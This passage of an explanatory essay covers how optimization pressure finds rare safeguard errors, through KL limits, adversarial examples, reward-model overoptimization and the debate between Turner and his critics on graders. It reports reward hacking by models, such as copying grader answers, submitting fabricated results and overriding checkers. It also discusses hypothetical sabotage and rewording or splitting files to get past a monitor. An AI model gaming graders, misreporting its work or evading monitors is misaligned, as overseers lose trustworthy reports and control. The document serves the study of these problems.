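Many training methods maximize the expected reward minus a penalty, *β* times the KL divergence from the original model. Beirami and colleagues note that the best policy for this objective multiplies each output's original probability by e<sup>*r*/*β*</sup>, where *r* is the output's reward, and rescales the results so that they add up to one.

Suppose that all ordinary outputs earn the same reward and every error earns Δ more. The odds of an error then grow by a factor of e<sup>Δ/*β*</sup>. If errors start at one in a million, the error rate rises to 0.1% when Δ is 7*β*, 2.2% at 10*β*, 50% at 13.8*β*, and 96% at 17*β*. Errors can thus stay uncommon over a wide range of settings and then come to make up most outputs within a narrow one. For example, when Δ is 8.5*β*, the error rate is about 0.5%, and halving *β* raises it to 96%. Real training may stop well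 short of the best policy, in which case the change would be smaller.

The average divergence can also hide where the change occurred, because developers usually average it over many prompts. Making a one-in-a-million error certain on one prompt in a thousand requires a divergence of 13.8 nats on that prompt, but adds only 0.014 nats to the average. Small differences also add up within a long answer, because the divergence of the whole answer is the sum of the average contributions from its tokens. A contribution of 0.01 nats per token comes to 14 nats over 1,400 tokens. In their work on estimating rare events, Yang and colleagues found that modest differences at each token produced very large differences in the probability of a whole output.

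Some alternatives to KL divergence, such as total variation distance, are worse. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give the same event. A policy allowed a total variation of 1% can put an extra 1% probability on whichever output earns the most reward, even if the original model would never produce it. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) points out that if the KL divergence is finite, any output that is impossible under the original model stays impossible.

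The same paper nevertheless warns against relying on a KL limit when the original policy is a model trained to imitate people. In an unprecedented situation, the imitator has no record of what people would do, so it cannot confidently rule out a simple policy that just maximizes reward. Switching to that policy may then add little KL divergence. For the KL limit, *p* is the error's probability in the current situation, which may be much higher in a new situation than the very small value measured in familiar ones.

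### Searches with and without feedback

Best-of-*n* is a blind search because the scores do not affect which samples the model writes next. A search that uses the result of one attempt to choose the next can reach much rarer events, if near misses look different from complete failures. The contractors in Ziegler and colleagues' experiment got this kind of feedback from the injury filter's score.

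Yang and colleagues compared Iterative Unalignment with other searches for rare events in language models. Iterative Unalignment calculates which way to move each of the model's weights to raise a substitute score. One competing method made local changes to an output and used a score to decide which to keep. It found no examples of events with verified probabilities below about one in 100,000. Another reinforced the most promising outputs it had sampled, and it too could fail where Iterative Unalignment succeeded.

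The score can be useful even if it describes only part of the event. In an example from Yang and colleagues, an agent gains extra permissions and then issues a destructive delete command. Rewarding the command alone would also favour attempts that fail for lack of permission, but it could still make the full event likely enough to find by sampling. Missing some of the ways a system can fail can make an estimate of the failure rate badly wrong, but it hardly matters to an attacker, who needs only one way that works.

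Knowing the safeguard's internals can make the search almost trivial. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network than the one described earlier to tell their two spheres apart. This network rotates the input, squares each of its 500 coordinates, multiplies each square by a learned coefficient, and adds the results. If the total exceeds 1, the network places the point on the outer sphere. It classifies every point correctly only if every coefficient lies between about 0.59 and 1.

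After the network had trained on a million examples, 325 of its 500 coefficients were outside this range. It made no errors on 20 million random points, and the researchers estimated its error rate at about 10<sup>−20</sup>, because on a typical point the coefficients that are too high and those that are too low cancel out. Finding an error by random sampling would take 66 bits of selection, but someone who can read the coefficients can find one by picking a coefficient outside the range and choosing a point that is zero in every other coordinate.

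A defence may also remove the feedback that a search relies on while leaving the errors in place. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) examined several published defences for image classifiers that had seemed to work because they made the gradient vanish. Standard searches use the gradient to choose which direction to move in, so they stopped finding errors. Other researchers had already shown that the errors were still there. Ford and colleagues found that the defences did not make the classifiers any better at recognizing images with random noise, which is a much easier test to run. When a search finds no errors, the reason may therefore be a weak search rather than a strong safeguard.

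### Average error and uniform error

There is one condition under which any amount of optimization is safe. Suppose a score is within *e* of the true value for every policy that the optimization could choose. Let *A* be the policy with the highest score, and *B* the policy with the highest true value. The true value of *A* is at least its score minus *e*. Its score is at least as high as *B*'s, and *B*'s score is at least *B*'s true value minus *e*. Putting these together,

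value of *A* ≥ value of *B* − 2*e*.

So choosing by score loses at most 2*e*, however powerful the search, and the loss can be that large. If *e* is 0.05, policies worth 0.80 and 0.70 might both score 0.75. The search may then choose the worse one and lose 0.10.

A small average error does not provide this guarantee. Suppose a score between 0 and 1 is right for all outputs except one in a million, which are worthless but score 1. Its average error on the original distribution is one in a million. A policy that always produces one of those outputs scores 1 but is worthless. The score's error for that policy is 1, so *e* is 1 and the guarantee is vacuous.

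A ratio limit caps how much likelier a policy can make any output than it was under the original distribution. If the cap is *M* and the score's average error on the original distribution is *a*, its average error under the policy is at most *Ma*. Choosing the highest-scoring policy within the limit therefore loses at most 2*Ma* compared with choosing the best one. If *M* is 1,000 and *a* is one in a million, that is 0.002. With the same *a* but only a KL limit of 5.9 nats, the average error can be 0.48. To use the ratio bound, the developer has to know *a* and enforce *M*, but training that changes a model's weights does not normally enforce any maximum ratio.

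Training usually improves an average, and it can make the worst case worse. Gilmer and colleagues started their simpler network with all 500 coefficients in the correct range, so that it made no errors anywhere. When they then trained it as usual, its average loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce, fell further, but the loss on the worst points rose quickly. After 1,000 training steps, a search could find errors.

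### How near rare errors lie

The results on spheres showed that a typical point can be very close to an error even when errors are too rare to find by random sampling. Ford and colleagues found a similar pattern in images. To a classifier, a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, or one point in a space with that many dimensions. Gaussian noise of scale *s* adds an independent random amount with standard deviation *s* to each number. The total length of the noise is about *s*√150,528, or 388*s*.

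The simplest case is a classifier whose errors all lie beyond a flat boundary. Whether noise pushes the image across depends only on how far it moves the image straight towards the boundary. That movement is a single random number with standard deviation *s*, however many dimensions the image has. A normal random number exceeds 2.33 standard deviations 1% of the time, so if noise causes an error 1% of the time, the boundary must be 2.33*s* away. In general, the distance is

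−*s*Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*),

where Φ<sup>−1</sup> is again the inverse of the normal distribution function. Random noise spreads its length over 150,528 directions, and almost none of it goes towards the boundary. A search can put all of its movement into the one direction that matters.

Real errors do not lie behind a flat boundary, but the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality covers error sets of any shape. Among sets with the same error rate under the noise, the one with a flat boundary is farthest from the typical noisy image. So at least half of the noisy versions of an image lie within −*s*Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*) of an error. This distance is about 2.3*s* for an error rate of 1%, 4.8*s* for one in a million, and 6*s* for one in a billion. Making errors 10,000 times rarer, from 1% to one in a million, only about doubles the distance. Even at one in a million, the distance to the nearest error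 is typically at most 1/80 of the length of the noise.

Ford and colleagues checked how close real classifiers come to this limit. For each test image, they made 1,000 noisy copies and used 200 gradient steps to search for the error nearest each copy. In all five models they tested, the median distance was close to the largest that the theorem allows at the model's error rate, so for noisy images like these the distance could grow much further only if the error rate fell.

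The theorem applies to the noisy copies, and the original image could be farther from any error, but the flat-boundary formula also worked fairly well for originals. With noise of length 31, an ImageNet classifier mistook one picture of a panda for a miniature poodle 0.1% of the time. The formula predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and a search found one at 0.189. When the researchers accepted any wrong answer, the search found an error at 0.024.

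The formula does not always hold. Ford and colleagues describe a classifier of handwritten digits that became more resistant to small changes after training on adversarial examples, but no better at handling noise, because its boundary was far from flat. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, also cautions that such results describe how probability is spread in high-dimensional spaces, not any particular classifier, and that real data may not look much like a uniform sphere.

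Using the same kind of handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the digits and lay at an average distance of 6.59 from a typical digit. An ordinary network they trained had an error rate of 0.7%, but its errors were only 1.3 away. The network's errors could therefore have been farther away without being any rarer.

### When the search must stay realistic

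Most searches for image errors can change any pixel in any way, so they may produce images that no camera or artist would. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, tested how much this freedom matters. They trained a network on 66 million small, generated pictures of curves to tell whether a curve crosses itself. A program drew every picture from a list of parameters, so they could search for errors either by changing the pixels directly or by changing the parameters, which always gives another genuine picture of a curve.

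The network was right on 98.75% of ordinary test pictures. Barely visible changes to the pixels cut its accuracy to 12.86%. When the search could change only the pictures' parameters, accuracy never fell below 94.8%, so confining the search to realistic pictures removed over 90% of the errors. The remaining errors tended to be on hard cases, such as curves that almost touch, where a person might also hesitate. The two searches measure the size of a change differently, so they may not have been equally strong, but allowing larger parameter changes did not make that search more successful.

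Adding random noise to the training pictures had nearly as large an effect. Accuracy under the pixel search rose to 92.84%, because the altered pictures now resembled ones the network had seen. At twice the resolution, with the same change per pixel, accuracy was 88.52%. Kindermans and Staats did not expect the defence to keep working as images grow, because the space around the realistic pictures expands quickly. They also had far more training data, with more accurate labels, than developers usually have for natural images.

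In the sphere experiment, by contrast, the search stayed within the set of genuine cases and still found errors near typical points. Confining a search to realistic inputs therefore does not always prevent it from finding errors. It can help only where the limit is enforced, and it is not enforced when a user can upload any file to a classifier.

Recent work confirms that the problem persists in images but does not settle its cause. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) trained 192 networks on three image datasets, each at four resolutions. They estimated how much of the space of possible images each class occupies. The share was so small, and shrank so fast as resolution rose, that one of the main theorems predicting unavoidable errors was no longer informative.

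Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that at higher image resolutions, each pixel had to change less to cause an error. For one undefended network that classified vegetable seeds, the mean squared change per pixel needed to fool it on 90% of the images fell about tenfold between 64 by 64 and 400 by 400 pixels. The larger image has 39 times as many pixels, so the total change, measured by its Euclidean length, roughly doubled. They leave open whether the trend comes from the geometry of the data or from the design of the networks.

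In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) look for the cause of adversarial examples in the networks. They collected images that a network confidently assigned to a class such as "cat" and estimated the number of independent directions in which these images vary. For 32-by-32 colour images, which have 3,072 dimensions, the estimate was about 3,060 for a standard network, compared with about 10 to 20 for real photographs of one class. Most of the images that the network confidently classified as cats looked like noise to a person. If the region a network labels "cat" extends in almost every direction, any picture of a dog is likely to be close to it.

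Across 18 networks, those with smaller regions were harder to fool, as this explanation predicts, although the comparison cannot prove that region size is the cause. Even the most robust networks had regions with around 250 dimensions by the same measure, far more than real photographs have. In one of these networks, the best available attacks still reduced accuracy to about 71% while changing each pixel value by at most 8 parts in 255.

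Salvatore and colleagues expect something similar in language models, where a great many gibberish sequences probably lead to any given next word, but they did not test this. Distances in these image experiments do not translate directly to text, because a word cannot change by a small fraction. The arithmetic of bits and the two limits on *q* depend only on probabilities, so they apply to text unchanged.

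## Where the pressure towards an error comes from

In most of the searches described so far, people were looking for errors on purpose. Researchers moved points along a sphere, and contractors reworded passages until a filter let them through. An AI system can also reach a safeguard's errors when nobody is looking for them. Training can strengthen answers that the grader (the person, program or model that scores the output) overrates. A trained model can also plan its actions to get a good evaluation, or pursue some outcome directly with values that differ slightly from what its developers intended. The source of the pressure affects whether fixing one flaw solves the problem or the problem reappears elsewhere.

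### Goodhart's law in training

Goodhart's law, from economic policy, is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In training, the measure is the grader's score. Developers want good answers but can reward only answers that score well, so when the grader overrates an answer, training makes that answer more likely.

Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies of AI evaluation and safety, use Manheim and Garrabrant's division of the law into four forms. For a reward model that scores written answers, they might look like this:

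- In the regressional form, the top-scoring answer is usually a good one that the reward model also happens to overrate.
- In the extremal form, longer answers are better within the range the reward model has seen, but training pushes their length far beyond that range.
- In the causal form, good answers tend to cite sources, so training adds citations, which do not in themselves make an answer good.
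- In the adversarial form, someone with other aims learns what the reward model favours and writes to suit it.

Ulurmak and Kurban warn that identifying which form is present requires evidence of the mechanism, not only a gap between score and quality. The adversarial form also requires another agent, but adversarial errors in the sense used so far can arise from training without one.

The regressional form can be fairly mild. Suppose an answer's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best-scoring of 1,000 answers will score about 4.6 on average, and half of that, 2.3, will be true quality. A perfect grader would have found an answer with a quality of 3.2. The errors reduce the benefit of selection, but drawing more answers still improves the result.

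### Over-optimizing a reward model

With real reward models, more selection can make the result worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in 2022. Human judgments were too expensive to collect at the scale they needed, so they used a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its outputs, then optimized a language model against the smaller ones. The scores from the smaller models kept rising, while the score from the large model rose at first and then fell.

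The curves had simple shapes. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. For best-of-*n* sampling, the change in the large model's score closely followed

*d*(*α* − *βd*),

and for reinforcement learning it followed

*d*(*α* − *β* ln *d*).

Here *α* reflects the early gain and *β* how quickly the errors reduce it. On the best-of-*n* curve, the score peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence at the peak. On the reinforcement learning curve, the whole gain is gone at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. A developer who sees only the smaller model's score gets no sign of having passed the peak.

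Larger reward models, and ones with more training data, allowed more real improvement. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning did not measurably change the large reward model's scores at a given divergence, so the penalty worked much like stopping early. The experiment may understate the problem, because the large reward model was only a stand-in for people. If both reward models overrated the same answers, the curves would show an improvement that human judges would not see.

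Developers have also met the problem in large systems. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's technical report on a reasoning model, describes it in training with a helpfulness reward model. If the reward model has systematic biases, the language model can learn to give answers that score highly but that people would not prefer, and it can get worse at complex reasoning.

### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

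How well a KL penalty works depends on how often the grader makes very large errors. Errors are heavy-tailed if their probability falls more slowly than any exponential as they get larger.

Suppose, for example, that the chance of the grader overrating an answer by more than *t* is 1/*t*<sup>2</sup>. Training could then raise the average score by about 20 in either of these ways:

- It could make 1% of outputs come from answers that the grader overrates by more than 1,000. These answers originally made up one output in a million, and the change costs about 0.08 nats of KL divergence.
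- It could make one output in 100,000 come from answers that the grader overrates by more than a million. These originally made up one output in a trillion, and the change costs about 0.00015 nats.

Using outputs further into the tail gives the same gain with even less divergence. Nearly all outputs stay as they were, so average true quality hardly changes. If the chance of an error larger than *t* were instead e<sup>−*t*</sup>, raising the average error by 20 would require a divergence of at least 16.9 nats, and if errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, it would require 200 nats.

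In 2024, Kwa and colleagues proved a general version of this result. When errors are heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward with arbitrarily little KL divergence from the original model, yet are no more useful than it. When errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, optimizing under a KL penalty can still improve that quality. The reward models they examined seemed to have light tails, so heavy tails may not explain the decline that Gao and colleagues found, but a future source of reward could have them.

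When a score has a maximum, the gains from grading errors can't be unlimited. Much current training uses graders that only pass or fail an answer, for instance by running tests on code. Such a grader can overrate an answer only by passing one that should fail, so training can gain much from these errors only if they become common, and testers can measure how common they are.

### Exploit rates before and after reinforcement learning

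*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models released in 2024 and 2025 on multi-step computer tasks, such as finding entries in a log or training a small classifier. An agent could do the tasks honestly or take shortcuts. In one run, OpenAI's o3 model found a file containing the grader's answers and copied them, finishing in two steps instead of the usual eight or so. This is reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend.

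The share of cases with an exploit ranged from 0% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The most informative comparison is between R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3 (0.6%), which come from the same base model. DeepSeek trained V3 mainly on example answers, but trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model. R1-Zero had the higher rate in all four families of tasks.

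The 0.6% may come from a single exploit. Each model attempted 40 separate tasks and 35 chains of one to seven tasks. If every task in a chain counts, each model attempted 180 tasks, and the two rates correspond to 1 and 25 exploits. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, but V3's true rate could easily be several times higher or lower than 0.6%.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning either. Thaman calls it observational because the two models' whole post-training differs. V3 was trained on example answers that may have taught it to work in ways that discourage shortcuts. R1-Zero was not trained on such answers, and their absence could explain some of the gap.

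*Countdown-Code* (2026) helps with this problem by following the same models through successive stages of training. During training, a model could earn reward by overriding the program that checked its answers. The researchers then tested the models on HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems, where the typical exploit was to write in the answers to the visible tests. Qwen3-8B's exploit rate rose from 3% after training on example solutions to 17% after reinforcement learning. Two other models also exploited more after training. The models had not simply memorized a trick, because the exploit on HumanEval was different from the one in training.

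Removing opportunities for exploits can work well even if the tendency to exploit remains. When Thaman made the environment harder to exploit, for example by removing the file of answers, exploit rates fell by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of about 88%, and the models completed as many tasks as before. But models that almost never used exploits on the standard tasks used them more often on harder versions, so their low rates seem to depend partly on being able to solve the task honestly.

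### Why traits spread in training

A behaviour can become more common in training because it earns reward or because it tends to accompany something that does. The Price equation, from evolutionary biology, covers both cases. Let *s* be 1 for outputs with some trait and 0 for the rest, and let *w* be an output's new probability divided by its old one. The change in the share of outputs with the trait is then

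Cov(*w*, *s*),

the covariance between the two under the old distribution. A trait spreads if outputs that have it gain probability on average relative to outputs that do not.

Suppose the checker from the earlier example, which misreads tables, passes 90% of answers that use a table and 80% of the others, and that 10% of the model's answers use a table at first. If each round of training multiplies an answer's probability by its chance of passing, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one, answers with tables make up 11.1% of the total after one round, 54% after 20 and about 93% after 40. Real training updates are less regular, but a small, steady advantage builds up in much the same way.

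*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) examines traits that earn no reward themselves. In a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions per prompt, the reward depended on a hidden measure of an action's quality. The researchers added a trait that correlated with quality but did not affect the reward. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. They then tested the Price equation on small language models.

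A safeguard's errors can spread in this way too. Suppose training rewards thorough answers, and thorough answers about chemistry happen to get past a filter more often, though the filter plays no part in training. The filter will miss more harmful answers, but these misses are still incidental errors, because nothing favours an answer for getting past the filter. The old error rate will be out of date, but the developers can measure it again and improve the filter. If training also rewarded answers for getting past the filter, further training would start to favour whatever the improved filter missed.

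*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common in reinforcement learning. The researchers have tested it on several models and training pipelines. They want developers to be able to find the pressure that spreads a misaligned trait and address that pressure directly. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computation, favours strategies that work across many environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, which means basing behaviour on beliefs about what the grader rewards.

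A simple calculation shows why variety in the training tasks could matter. Suppose every reward strengthens the pattern behind it by 10%, and training gives 200 rewards. At the start, each habit that suits one kind of task is 100,000 times as strong as reward-seeking. If all the tasks are of one kind, the habit and reward-seeking grow equally, so the habit stays 100,000 times as strong. If there are four kinds, each habit is rewarded only 50 times, while reward-seeking can be rewarded all 200 times and end up about 16 times as strong as any of the habits. This calculation ignores that a model seldom uses a weak pattern and so is seldom rewarded for it, which would slow the growth of reward-seeking or stop it from taking hold.

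*Physics of RL* studies the question with a toy mathematical model. In the model, the rarer reward-seeking reasoning was at the start, the more variety training needed before that reasoning dominated. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability multiplied the variety needed by about the same factor. It remains a hypothesis that this happens in real training.

Training can select the computation behind a behaviour as well as the behaviour. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) proposes describing language models by the internal computations that influence their actions, and adopts the idea that these patterns gain or lose influence through selection. A checker that misreads tables might leave a model with a habit of writing them, or it might strengthen a pattern that predicts the checker's verdict and picks whatever will pass. Both earn the same reward while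 the flaw exists. Once the developers fix it, a model with the habit keeps writing tables, which the checker now reads correctly, but a model that aims at the verdict has a reason to look for another flaw.

### Aiming at the evaluation

One of R1-Zero's runs in Thaman's benchmark looks like this kind of planning. The task was to prepare some data, train a classifier on it and report its accuracy. The model read the code for checking submissions and worked out that it never opened the trained classifier. It then submitted an empty file with plausible made-up results, which passed. A hidden recalculation exposed the exploit. In its reasoning, the model described this as putting a valid submission first because time was short. A single run cannot show whether the model had a lasting aim of satisfying graders, but in this one it searched for what the checker would accept.

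In 2022, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued against designing agents in which an actor proposes plans, a grader rates them, and the actor's only aim is a high rating. Suppose the developers want diamonds, so the grader estimates how many diamonds each plan will produce. To the actor, a plan that would yield many diamonds is no better than one that the grader mistakenly gives the same estimate. If the most overrated plan scores higher than any accurately rated one, the actor prefers it. The actor therefore has an incentive to find any flaw that raises the grader's rating, and a more capable actor will find more of them.

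Turner illustrated this with a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could make him care about working hard, or about doing what she would judge to be working hard. The two look the same at first, but suppose the mother is attracted to the gym teacher and, without noticing, thinks better of plans that involve the teacher. A son who cares about her judgment will start spending time near the gym. As he gets smarter, he will find stranger flaws in her judgment, and eventually he may find an argument that makes her approve of anything. If he cared about working hard instead, he would have no reason to look for such flaws.

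In Turner's view, the problem would arise even if the goal were much simpler than human values. A grader for planting flowers would also have to be right about every plan the actor could devise. The actor doesn't need to tamper with a physical grader either. If it aimed for a plan that Albert Einstein would have rated highly, it would still gain by finding plans that Einstein would have misjudged. Turner estimated a chance of about 95% that developers will fail to train a grader secure against an actor of comparable intelligence.

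His argument concerns a trained model's goals, and he explicitly excluded the ordinary use of graders in training. Reward can shape a model's habits without becoming its goal. He also expected little trouble when an actor has only a few simple actions, because there would be few ways to fool the grader.

When an actor wants a high rating, the largest grader error it can reach matters, however small the average error is.

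### Imperfect values that steer the search

Turner proposes instead an agent that pursues the outcome itself. He thinks of values as influences on decisions, many of them small and tied to particular situations. Someone who likes candy might reach for it when it is in view, plan a trip to the shop when hungry, and salivate at the word. Without one of these influences, the person would still like candy. On this account, the person's values guide the search for plans, and no part of the person is searching for a plan that would exploit flaws in those values.

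Such values can therefore be imperfect without much harm. In one example, Turner compares two people who are fanatical about diamonds, one preferring pink and the other white. He expects that both would make diamonds even if they became vastly more intelligent, unlike an actor that cared only about a grader's estimate of diamonds.

An agent that can predict its own thinking would also have a reason to avoid whatever triggers its errors. Turner describes a man who is kind except in one holiday home, where he becomes abusive. If he knows this and cares about his wife, he will avoid the house. Similarly, an agent that wants diamonds would avoid a line of thought that it expected would lead it to overrate a plan, because that mistake would leave it with fewer diamonds. It might still choose an overrated plan by accident, but it would not seek one out.

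An agent's own evaluation of plans can be treated as a safeguard with residual errors. An agent that pursues diamonds encounters these errors incidentally, while one that pursues high evaluations encounters them adversarially, because its search favors plans that the evaluation overrates. Turner's claim that imperfect values can be harmless depends on the agent's search encountering errors only incidentally.

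### Objections to the distinction

Other researchers objected that a capable agent's plans are strongly selected whatever its design, so the selection criterion is what matters. Training can instil the wrong values. A developer might see a picture of diamonds on a camera feed, mistake it for real diamonds and reward the agent. The agent could then come to value such pictures and pursue them with all its ability, even though there would be no grader to fool. Showing that direct values are safer would require comparing the chance of instilling bad values with the chance of building a grader that the agent can exploit.

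This objection seems right, but it concerns a different kind of imperfection from the ones in Turner's examples. A model that lacks one of many influences towards diamonds, or prefers pink ones, still makes diamonds, while a model that values pictures of diamonds does not. Small gaps in a value may do little harm even when valuing the wrong object does a great deal. Nobody yet has a reliable way to tell from a model's behaviour in training which of these two flaws it has.

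Critics also pointed out that agents with direct values evaluate plans too. Suppose an AI that runs many diamond factories finds a process that saves energy but adds some impurities. It has to decide how impure a stone can be and still count as a diamond. At that scale even a 0.001% saving is valuable, so the AI has a reason to consider many borderline processes. Its search will tend to find cases where its concept of a diamond is weakest.

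A wide search can produce errors that the agent never wanted. Suppose an agent's values badly overrate one plan in a million. If it compares five plans drawn at random, the chance that at least one is overrated is five in a million. If it compares a million, the chance is 63%, and an overrated plan among them will probably rank highest. Keeping the search narrow helps only if the process that generates the plans doesn't favor overrated ones.

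The two agents still differ. The one that wants diamonds can distrust a rating that looks too good, check the plan in another way, or adjust for its own tendency to overrate plans, which in the earlier example with normal distributions means halving every score. The one that wants the rating gains nothing from such checks. But the adjustment works only if the agent has a roughly correct idea of its own errors, and Turner acknowledged that a wide search could also find the flaws in that idea.

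A grader only has to be good enough that this particular actor cannot exploit its errors, and it could examine the actor's reasoning as well as the finished plan. The large drop in exploits after Thaman hardened the environment gives this reply some support. However, the models in that test came across the shortcuts during ordinary work, and a more capable agent might search much harder for exploits.

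Another critic doubted that agents would stay the way Turner describes them. As an agent becomes more capable, it may study its own habits, work out what they seem to be for and adopt that as an explicit goal. It would then optimize hard for this summary of its values, and small mistakes in the summary could become serious. Turner agreed in the discussion that changes in the strength of an agent's values could cause abrupt changes in behaviour, and considered this a key source of danger.

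### The inputs an AI in fact meets

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has argued for a weaker requirement, that an AI's motivations need to be safe only on the inputs it actually receives. This fits Turner's view that values can be imperfect. If some bizarre sequence of symbols would turn a well-behaved model against its users, but the model never sees it, the flaw does no harm. Requiring good behaviour on every possible input would set a standard that no person meets either.

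How much this helps depends on who chooses the inputs. A rare failure may never come up in ordinary use, but attackers who can send the model messages will choose inputs that make it fail. A value-driven agent is also vulnerable, as Turner accepted, because someone else can search for such inputs even if the agent itself avoids doing so.

The agent's abilities also affect which inputs it encounters. Every plan it considers is in effect an input to its values, so a wider search tests those values on more cases. A more capable agent may also have options that no earlier model had, such as a real chance to disable its oversight. Developers can simulate that situation in a test, but they may not be able to do so convincingly. The inputs that matter most may therefore be missing from the evidence that the agent is safe.

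Similarly, an external safeguard only has to be right about the outputs it receives, but the agent chooses those outputs. Suppose a monitor blocks an agent from sending a file. The agent does not value the monitor's approval for its own sake, but it can reword the request, split the file or try another route until something gets through. Turner's argument concerns the evaluator that the agent uses to choose its plans. It does not extend to a monitor that blocks what the agent wants, because an agent with direct values also benefits from that monitor's errors.

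## Whether current models' failures are random or directed

An agent can exploit a monitor's errors only if its behaviour is consistent enough to pursue a goal. If it fails in a different way each time, it will meet those errors at about the rate measured in testing. Experiments published in 2026 give evidence for both random and directed failures, but the evidence for each comes mostly from different kinds of task.

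### Bias and variance in a model's errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail because they pursue the wrong goal or because they are a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal at all. They usually gave a model each task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts. Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance measures how widely the individual answers scatter around that average:

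error = bias² + variance.

Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its answers vary but are right on average.

Coding tasks show most simply how the measure behaves. In SWE-bench, an agent repairs faults in real software and a set of automatic tests checks the repair. Hägele and colleagues score a passed test as 1 and a failed one as 0, and compare the result with a perfect row of 1s. If a model passes some test with probability *p*, its average squared error on that test is 1 − *p*. The squared bias is (1 − *p*)², and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). Dividing the variance by the error gives

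error-incoherence = *p*.

Over many tests, incoherence is the average pass rate, with each test weighted by how often the model fails it. Two models with the same score can therefore have very different incoherence. A model that always passes half of the tests and always fails the other half has an incoherence of 0, while a model that passes each test half the time has an incoherence of 0.5.

For multiple-choice questions, the researchers asked for a probability for each option and used a KL-divergence version of the same split. Two other versions gave similar results. The questions came from GPQA, a set of hard science problems, and MMLU, which covers general knowledge. The researchers also used questions about AI risk, such as how a model would react to being disconnected. The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 family, all from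 2025.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

Across these tasks, errors became less consistent as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so difficulty alone might explain this. To check, Hägele and colleagues split the answers to each GPQA question at the median reasoning length, and the attempts at each SWE-bench task at the median number of actions. The longer halves were much more incoherent than the shorter ones, but about equally accurate.

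This comparison rules out differences between questions as the explanation, but it does not show that length causes the inconsistency. A run may be long because the model's reasoning has already gone wrong. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that extra reasoning alone causes the inconsistency.

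Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on MMLU at every level of difficulty. On easy questions, their remaining errors were also more consistent than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, their errors were equally inconsistent or more so, though this trend was noisy.

In a synthetic experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate an optimizer, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to follow a long path there without drifting.

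Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI systems are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a misaligned goal. If so, averaging several attempts should help a great deal, because random errors cancel out. When they averaged up to 32 answers from o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias did not change. However, an agent usually cannot undo an action such as deleting a file, so it cannot average over several attempts at it.

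### What inconsistent answers can hide

The measure counts almost any rare failure as incoherent. Suppose a model deliberately sabotages one coding run in 100 and does honest, successful work in the rest. It passes the tests 99% of the time, so its incoherence is 0.99, the same as for a model that fails at random in one run in 100. To tell the two apart, testers would have to find out what distinguishes the failed runs. If the model sabotages runs only when it believes that nobody will check, anyone who knows what it believes can predict every failure.

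An agent with a consistent aim can also behave differently from run to run. An agent trying to pass a test might edit the test in one run, copy the answer in another and invent a result in a third, because each run offers different opportunities. Multiple-choice questions don't let a model pursue one aim in such different ways.

The tasks also limit the conclusion. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the model's deviation from its training objective and the objective's deviation from what the developers intended. They believe the second part was negligible in their tasks, where the target was the right answer. They worry that the second part would come to dominate where developers specify the objective poorly, because variance and the first part should shrink as models improve. Their evidence therefore concerns errors that nothing rewards, and they say it makes research on reward hacking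 and misspecified goals relatively more important.

They offer two reasons why capable models might stay incoherent, without testing either. The first is that a language model is a system that moves from one state to the next, and very few such systems act as optimizers unless someone works hard to make them. The second is that random deviations build up over a long run unless something corrects them. However, reinforcement learning works against both, since it strengthens whatever raises a score, and an agent that can see its score during a task can use it to correct its deviations. If each attempt at an exploit has a 5% chance of working by luck, an agent that can see whether an attempt worked and keeps trying has about a 95% chance of succeeding within 60 attempts.

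A small share of directed failures can also matter more than a large share of random ones. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 failures are random and the other 10 are attempts to get past a reviewer. The reviewer catches 99% of the random failures, which tend to look broken, but only 40% of the directed ones, which the model has made to look right. About 10 random failures and 6 directed ones get through. If a better model makes a tenth as many random failures and the same number of directed ones, about 1 random failure and 6 directed ones get through.

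### Teaching two copies opposite beliefs

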